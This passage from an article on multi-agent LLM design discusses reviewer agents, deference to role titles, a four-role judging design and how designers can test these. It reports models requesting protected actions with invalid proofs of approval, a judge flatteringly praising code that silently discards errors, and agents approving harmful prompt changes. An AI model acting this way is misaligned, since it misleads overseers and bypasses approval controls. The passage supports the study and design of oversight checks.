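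These reviewers were very weak at the policy tasks, so the 88.5% rate is weak evidence of how often a stronger reviewer would spoil good work. The gate also needs a requirement that software can check. Software that can verify the reviewer's proof could usually check the first agent's choice directly, so the reviewer mainly contributes a replacement for that choice.

In a further test on 48 of the policy tasks, Ali let reviewers choose whether to keep the proposal, replace it or escalate the case. Qwen kept all 48 best options, all 48 lesser ones and 19 of the 48 proposals that broke the requirement. Mistral replaced all 48 best options with worse ones, even though it was allowed to keep them. It also improved 30 of the 48 lesser options to the best one, and made 47 of the 48 rule-breaking proposals meet the requirement. Neither model escalated a case.

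Software can also enforce limits on what an agent does. Zhu, Chen and colleagues gave models invalid proofs of approval, and Nemotron and Llama 4 Maverick still requested the protected action in 52% and 54% of trials. The tool checked each proof and blocked every request. But such a check only confirms that the right parties signed, so if a payment needs two of three signatures, an attacker who controls two signers can get a false claim through.

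### Examiner, advocate, challenger and adjudicator

A single judge model usually gathers the facts, weighs them and gives a verdict all at once. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) proposes dividing this work among four roles, using code grading as the example.

1. The Examiner lists facts about the code, such as where it discards errors, and may not score it.
2. The Advocate argues for the highest score that those facts support.
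3. The Challenger argues for a low score. Some defects carry automatic limits, so a confirmed serious memory leak holds the robustness score to 2 out of 5 or lower.
4. The Adjudicator checks the Challenger's findings against the Examiner's list, then gives reasons followed by scores.

The design responds to cases such as one where a judge model scored code 4 out of 5 and praised its silent discarding of every error as defensive programming. An Examiner would only record that the code discards errors, which leaves less room for a flattering description.

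Wahi hasn't tested the design and makes no claims about its performance. If one model plays all four roles, the other three may never raise a defect that the Examiner overlooks, however vigorously they argue. Wahi also warns that debate can make a verdict more confident without making it more accurate.

Wahi ran a related system for months, mostly on contract and compliance reviews. It improves the prompts that other agents use. One agent diagnoses failures, another drafts a change to the prompt, and a "Teacher" approves or rejects the draft. Only a fourth agent has tools, so only it can apply a change. The roles differ in authority but run on models of similar ability. Automatic checks can reject a change even after the Teacher approves it, and the Teacher can't overrule them.

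Over about 50 rounds, the automatic checks stopped or reversed 13 changes. A second agent with the title of Teacher had approved six of these, but testing showed that they lowered results, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Wahi didn't compare the system with a single agent facing the same checks, so it isn't clear how much the division into roles contributed.

### What titles are good for

Dividing work into roles can help even when one model fills every role. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Precise but Uncoupled*, tested gpt-oss-120b on 4,181 competition mathematics problems. A team with a planner, an executor and a reviewer solved 85.2% of them, while a single agent allowed repeated attempts solved 78.8%. The team also generated about eight times as much text, so some of the gain may come from extra computation.

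Three agents in an open discussion did better still, at 89.2%, using about 13 times as much text as the single agent. The dedicated reviewer was more often right when it raised a problem (86% of the time, compared with 64% in the discussion), but a useful critique changed the next answer only 34% of the time in the team with roles, compared with 94% in the discussion. The executor deferred too rarely, even though its critic was labelled a reviewer. Requiring the executor to acknowledge each critique lowered accuracy, while putting the critique directly into its working text helped somewhat. The discussion also required all three agents to approve an answer, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of roles.

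Ignoring titles would have drawbacks too. In the experiments by Pappu and colleagues, teams lost accuracy by compromising with a member that actually knew more. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2025 report from Australia's Gradient Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues add that agents are more likely to reinforce each other's errors when none is assigned to criticize or verify.

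Developers can make titles more informative by basing them on an agent's access or track record. A system could reserve "database specialist" for the agent that can query the database, or "senior reviewer" for one with a low rate of false objections on recent cases. It could also show the reviewer's record beside the title, since the small models that Batra and colleagues tested responded more to a track record than to status.

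### A test for designers

A designer can measure each term in the reviewer formula with a set of cases from the intended job that have known answers.

1. Run the first agent alone on each case, several times. This gives *a* and shows how often the answer changes by chance.
2. Have the reviewer check those answers, once with its title and once without. This gives *e* and *q*, and shows whether the title changes the reviewer's own work.
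3. Sort the reviewer's objections into right and wrong ones, and show each to the first agent with a senior title, a junior title and no speaker. Keep the text identical. This gives *h* and *b* for each version.
4. Ask the first agent to reconsider without showing it any objection, to find out how many changes happen anyway.
5. Plant a senior reviewer that is always wrong and a junior one that is always right, then swap their titles.

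The results might look like this, again with invented numbers. The last two columns assume that the first agent is right 80% of the time and that the reviewer gives the right answer in half of the cases the first agent gets wrong.

| Source of the objection | Gives way when the objection is wrong | Gives way when it is right | Change in accuracy if *e* = 10% | Change in accuracy if *e* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
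| No speaker | 40% | 50% | +1.8 points | −1.4 points |
| Junior reviewer | 38% | 49% | +1.9 points | −1.2 points |
| Senior reviewer | 55% | 62% | +1.8 points | −2.6 points |

In this example, the senior title makes the agent much more deferential. The extra deference hardly matters if the reviewer objects to 10% of correct answers, but it doubles the damage if the reviewer objects to 20%. Measuring only how often the agent changed its answer would miss this difference. Most of the influence also remains when the objection isn't attributed to anyone, as in Hu and Qu's experiments.

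Small tests will often miss a rise of five or ten percentage points in how often the agent gives way. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40%, a test needs about 350 objections for each version, and detecting a rise from 30% to 35% takes nearly 1,400. Using the same objections in every version reduces these numbers.

For groups, Reid and colleagues also suggest measuring how often an agent abandons a right answer when the majority is wrong, and how many peers have to agree before it does. Even when no right answer is known, they suggest measuring whether an agent criticizes a proposal less often in a group than when reviewing it alone, and how often the group ignores a dissenting point. If a language model scores the conversations, the designer should first compare its scores with those of human readers.

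Reid and colleagues recommend moving from simple simulations to an isolated copy of the real system, then to a small pilot, and finally to full use with monitoring. People often supervise a pilot more closely than the finished system, which can hide problems between agents. Because simulations leave things out, Reid and colleagues also suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor. With a factor of 3, a designer who saw 4% of right answers spoiled in simulation would plan for 12%. The factor is a matter of judgment, and a pilot gives a better basis for choosing it.

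Small changes in wording can alter how agents behave, so Reid and colleagues advise repeating tests with paraphrased prompts. A new model or tool also calls for a new test, because the old values of *e*, *q*, *h* and *b* may no longer apply.
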